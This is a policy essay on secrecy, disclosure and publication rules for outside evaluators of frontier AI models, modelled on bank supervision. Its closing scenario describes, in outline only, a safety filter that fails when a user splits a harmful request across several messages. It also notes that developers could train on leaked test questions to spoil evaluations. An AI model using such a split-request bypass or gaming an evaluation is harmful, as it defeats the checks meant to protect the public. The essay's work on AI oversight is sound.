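Two publications could help turn this into detailed rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts a developer's information into structural, procedural, operational and technical, and weighs how sensitive each is. Disclosing internal governance documents, for instance, may hurt a company's reputation but create little security risk. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on a matrix that matches types of model access with their risks.

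Classifying information this way doesn't settle the hardest cases. A person familiar with past dealings with developers told Reuters that the intellectual property developers care about most can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. METR's study of the speed-up in Anthropic's research had this problem. A statute can only set who decides such cases and how much weight public safety gets.

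Protection for commercial secrets should also expire sooner than it does in banking. The EU presumes that most business secrets lose their importance after five years, which is a long time in an industry that replaces its leading models within months. Two years might be a better presumption for training methods, though a developer could show that a particular method still matters. The time limit should apply only to commercial secrets, much as the EU's five-year rule does, because information such as instructions for making a pathogen stays dangerous however old the model that produced it is.

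In the United States, the definition would have to work with FOIA, which has no general exemption for information that is dangerous but unclassified. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Navy could not use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps of possible blast damage around a weapons depot. Congress could solve this by passing a statute that keeps the information secret, since FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute. Any such statute passed since 2009 has to cite the exemption.

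### The developer's own records

The secrecy rules would need to exclude an AI developer's own business records, just as the rules for banks exclude a bank's own records. Otherwise, a developer could try to keep an alarming safety memo secret by sending it to an evaluator. The exclusion would also let the developer discuss its safety plans with customers or another evaluator.

The banking rules suit AI evaluation less well when a document includes the examiner's opinion. Banks can't publish even good ratings, because people would then infer that banks that didn't publish had bad ones. With AI developers, that inference is mostly welcome. If three developers publish their evaluators' conclusions and a fourth doesn't, customers can ask why, and their suspicion won't cause a run as it could at a bank. But that suspicion might make the fourth developer less open with its evaluator, which is the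 same problem Prescott identified for banks.

Freedom to publish an evaluation could also encourage developers to quote only its flattering sentences, or to hire the most lenient evaluator. The statute could require them to publish the evaluator's public summary in full or not at all. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

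### Evidence in lawsuits

After hackers broke into Capital One, a security consultant wrote a report on the breach, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. Charnock and colleagues cite the case as a warning to AI developers, which may hesitate to give evaluators incident reports or board minutes that a plaintiff could then demand. They also worry that voluntary evaluations could be unfair, because developers that let evaluators in would take on legal risks that other developers can avoid by refusing.

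Charnock and colleagues propose a contract that requires the evaluator to seek a protective order against any legal demand for the developer's information and, unless the law forbids it, to tell the developer about the demand. A contract can do little more than that, so stronger protection would need a statute. Congress already lets banks show privileged legal advice to their supervisors without losing the privilege against others, and it could extend this selective waiver to developers that share such advice with approved evaluators.

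The evaluator's own notes need separate protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, a private nonprofit that regulates auditors, and made its inspection files privileged, so litigants can't obtain them in civil lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit to oversee AI auditors. If Congress created one, it could give that nonprofit's files the same protection.

But such a strong privilege could be unfair to people whom a model has harmed. Suppose an evaluator warned a developer that its chatbot encouraged suicidal users, and the developer released it anyway. If a user then died by suicide, the family would want that warning more than any other document, because it would show what the company knew. The research on polluters also found no evidence that an audit privilege made companies disclose more violations. It seems easier to justify a qualified privilege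 that covers the evaluator's notes and draft opinions but not the facts, the final report or any warning the developer received.

### Who else may be told

Bank regulators can pass confidential information to other authorities through legal gateways. An AI evaluator that finds a serious danger may need to reach a security agency the same day, and its contract may not allow it. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the problem is serious or unresolved. In exceptional cases, evaluators would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this last step will be hard to arrange while evaluations are voluntary.

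Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. For their second-highest level of assurance, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

Developers may not trust the government with this information. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company might reasonably fear that information about its weaknesses would reach people with political reasons to use it. A statute could reduce this risk by naming the office that receives a report, limiting what it may do with the report, and requiring a record of everyone who reads it.

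The regime would also have to cover sharing with foreign institutes. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, raising fears in Britain that only Washington would review such models. If the law included a gateway allowing disclosure to foreign institutes, the American testing centre could send Britain its findings without the model. The EU lets its supervisors share secrets abroad only where the recipient has equivalent protection, and an American statute could require the same. Britain's freedom of information law exempts confidential information from foreign governments, but officials have to weigh that exemption against the public interest, so they couldn't promise absolute secrecy.

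Whatever the gateways are, the government should publish the rules for them. After US officials refused to publish their framework for voluntary model reviews, Semafor reported industry concern that firms not briefed on it might stay out of the reviews. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA and sued. The government produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

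The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that secret evaluations invite suspicion whatever the result. People may suspect cronyism or a careless evaluator if the government approves a model, and may doubt the government's motives if it calls a model unsafe. Cato accepts that the government should withhold details that would help attackers. That justifies redacting particular results, but not hiding who may read a developer's files.

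### Keeping the files safe

Like bank examiners, AI evaluators can limit what hackers could steal from them by reading the most sensitive material on site. They should almost never need to take model weights away. Charnock and colleagues point to similar practices. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. In patent lawsuits, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers and leave without copies.

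A developer may be able to watch an evaluator who works on its equipment. If it sees the test questions, it can train the next model to answer them, which would spoil the test much as advance lists spoiled the inspections of KPMG. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests. But *Position* (2025), which argues for protecting both sides' secrets, notes that a developer may want to check during an evaluation that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits.

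Technology can help with this conflict. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, so that Anthropic couldn't read the questions and the institute couldn't copy the model. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. A more recent pilot also hid the evaluator's prompts from Google, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

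These methods can't yet fully replace legal duties. Brundage and colleagues note that the enclave tests with Anthropic used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes hardware that would let evaluators study a model's internal computations without seeing its weights, on the grounds that developers won't otherwise grant such access. That view is too pessimistic about access in general, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already let evaluators into their offices. But even with enclaves, people will still have to interview engineers and read board minutes, and only a legal duty can protect the secrets they learn that way.

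The statute should also require evaluators to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, even if they don't yet know which developers it affects. If the stolen files could help someone attack other systems, the evaluator would have to tell the government too. Small evaluators may struggle to pay for this level of security, which could leave the work to a few large accounting and consulting firms. A publicly funded secure facility shared by several evaluators would reduce that cost, though it would also be an attractive target.

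### A right to warn

US trade secret law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. This protection may not help an AI evaluator, because a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. A researcher who found that an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent might have no violation to report.

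Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report reasonable concerns about serious safety risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. They also want a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed limits. They concede that it may be hard to decide which concerns should qualify for whistleblowing. A mistaken alarm could badly damage a company, and a vague right to report might let an unhappy researcher reveal almost anything.

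The regime could let evaluators report a reasonable concern to a named official in confidence, even if they turn out to be wrong. They could go public only if the danger was imminent and the official hadn't acted within a short deadline, and even then they couldn't reveal how to cause the harm. Evaluators would still have to judge what counts as imminent, but the official would normally hear about the danger before the public did.

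The developer's staff also need protection. According to Charnock and colleagues, employees may informally tell an evaluator about concerns they haven't raised with management. They need the evaluator to keep their names from their employer. This is a version of the candor argument that bank secrecy rules mostly don't address. A contract that lets the developer inspect the evaluator's notes could expose these employees, so the statute should make their identities confidential and forbid the developer from trying to find out who they are.

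### Publishing without a veto

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised evaluators editorial independence. The next month, Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about revealing trade secrets.

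Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could say when OpenAI had made large cuts.

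Evaluators may also hold back even when a developer can't veto what they publish. METR acknowledges that it offered companies a "silent exit option" and contested relatively few redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what future assessments should disclose. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to return next year has a reason to avoid some disputes, and a legal right to publish would only partly remove that reason.

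Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Developers could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings but not hide that an evaluation had taken place. This might persuade more developers to take part, but it would let them suppress the results that matter most, and the paper ultimately calls for guarantees against that.

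American bank regulators have published their final enforcement orders since 1989 while keeping examinations secret. An AI statute could follow this precedent by giving evaluators a right to publish their conclusions, a description of the access they had and the reasons for each redaction. If an evaluator and a firm disagreed about a redaction, an independent arbiter could read the passage and decide within two weeks. The arbiter would need technical and legal expertise, and would be one more person with access to the confidential information.

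A right to publish conclusions wouldn't fully satisfy Cotra, who wants the evidence to be public too. Illinois's SB 315 is more modest. According to MINT Research, from 2028 it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A developer can't avoid an awkward report by declining an evaluation that the law requires.

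Even a short conclusion can be dangerous if attackers learn from it that a particular safeguard doesn't work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. The same incentive would suit AI, but 12 months is too long. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an AI evaluator could do the same for a model that is already on sale. For an unreleased model, the deadline should be the release, so that customers don't start using the model without knowing about the weakness.

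The rest of the file could be released after five years, since the OCC's proposed 25 years would be too long for AI. Researchers could then check whether evaluators had judged risks correctly while some of the same people were still working in the field. Evaluators would have to keep their records until then, which would give hackers more time to steal them. Storing one encrypted copy offline with an independent archive would reduce that risk, and the archive could withhold anything still dangerous.

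### Making developers answer

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The objection is right about the law, because a bank that locks out its examiners faces penalties, while a developer that ends an evaluation mainly risks bad publicity and perhaps a claim for breach of contract.

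*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* studies supervisors with wide discretion and powers to gather information, as a model for overseeing AI companies. A government body with such powers could order a developer to answer an evaluator's questions, so a private organisation wouldn't need the power to punish. The statute would also need to make it a crime to give false answers to an approved evaluator, because the US crime of lying to a federal official about an official matter generally doesn't cover lying to an evaluator such as METR.

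But forcing firms to disclose information works only if someone knows what to ask. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says that governments don't yet know whether and how they should regulate AI, whereas drug inspectors check factories against established requirements. It adds that AI firms might manipulate the information they share, as banks tend to do in stress tests. A developer could answer every question truthfully and never mention an experiment that worried its engineers. The statute could require developers to report certain dangers without being asked, but managers would then have a reason not to look for them.

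Brundage and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't need a statute. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors can. This puts some pressure on a developer that cares about the published result, but none on one that would rather not be evaluated at all.

### One unreleased model

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days. An evaluator finds that the model can break into the control systems of water utilities. The developer has a filter to block requests for such attacks, but it fails when a user spreads a request over several messages.

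The table compares three sets of rules. The bank-style rule covers a government supervisor with rules like the Federal Reserve's. The FOIA-style rule covers a federal testing agency that has no secrecy statute and has made the developer no promises about the results of its own tests. The contract covers a private evaluator. It lets the developer redact the evaluator's reports and has no provision for emergencies.

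| Who wants to know | Bank-style rule | FOIA-style rule | Contract alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Immediately, but it can't publish the finding | Immediately, and it can publish | Immediately, and it can publish unless the contract forbids it |
| A US security agency | When the supervisor approves sharing | Immediately | When the developer agrees |
| The British institute | If there is a foreign gateway and Britain promises secrecy | Immediately for the test results, unless the agency classifies them | When the developer agrees |
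| Water utilities | Only with the supervisor's special permission | Immediately for the test results, unless the agency classifies them | When the developer agrees |
| A journalist | Only a final order, if there is one; the file perhaps after 25 years | After a FOIA request, unless an exemption applies | When the evaluator publishes, after redactions and any delay |
| Someone harmed after the release, who sues | The facts during the lawsuit, and the opinions if the court finds the need strong enough | Through FOIA or a court demand | Through a subpoena, perhaps under a protective order |

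The bank-style rule could leave the utilities unprotected, because its gateways mainly allow disclosure to other authorities. The FOIA-style rule lets the agency warn the utilities at once, but a journalist could request the results the same day. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, so it might have to decide whether to release the method for beating the filter before the developer had fixed the filter. It could classify the method, but probably not every embarrassing detail around it.

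Under the contract alone, the developer could release the model on day 30 while still discussing redactions with the evaluator. A researcher who went to the government anyway would risk a lawsuit, and trade secret law might not protect them if the developer hadn't broken any law.

Under the statute described here, the evaluator would report the finding to the developer and the named security agency on the first day. The agency could pass it to the British institute and warn the utilities to check their systems, without naming the model or explaining how to beat the filter. The developer would have until the release to fix the filter, and the evaluator would then test it again.

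By day 30 the evaluator could publish its conclusion that the model had a dangerous capability, and whether the repaired filter had passed. The developer couldn't veto this, but it could ask the arbiter to remove technical details. The commercial parts of the file would become public after a few years, while the method for attacking water systems would stay secret as long as it remained dangerous. If the filter still failed on day 30 and the developer released the model anyway, the agency could warn the public, but it would need a separate legal power to stop the release.
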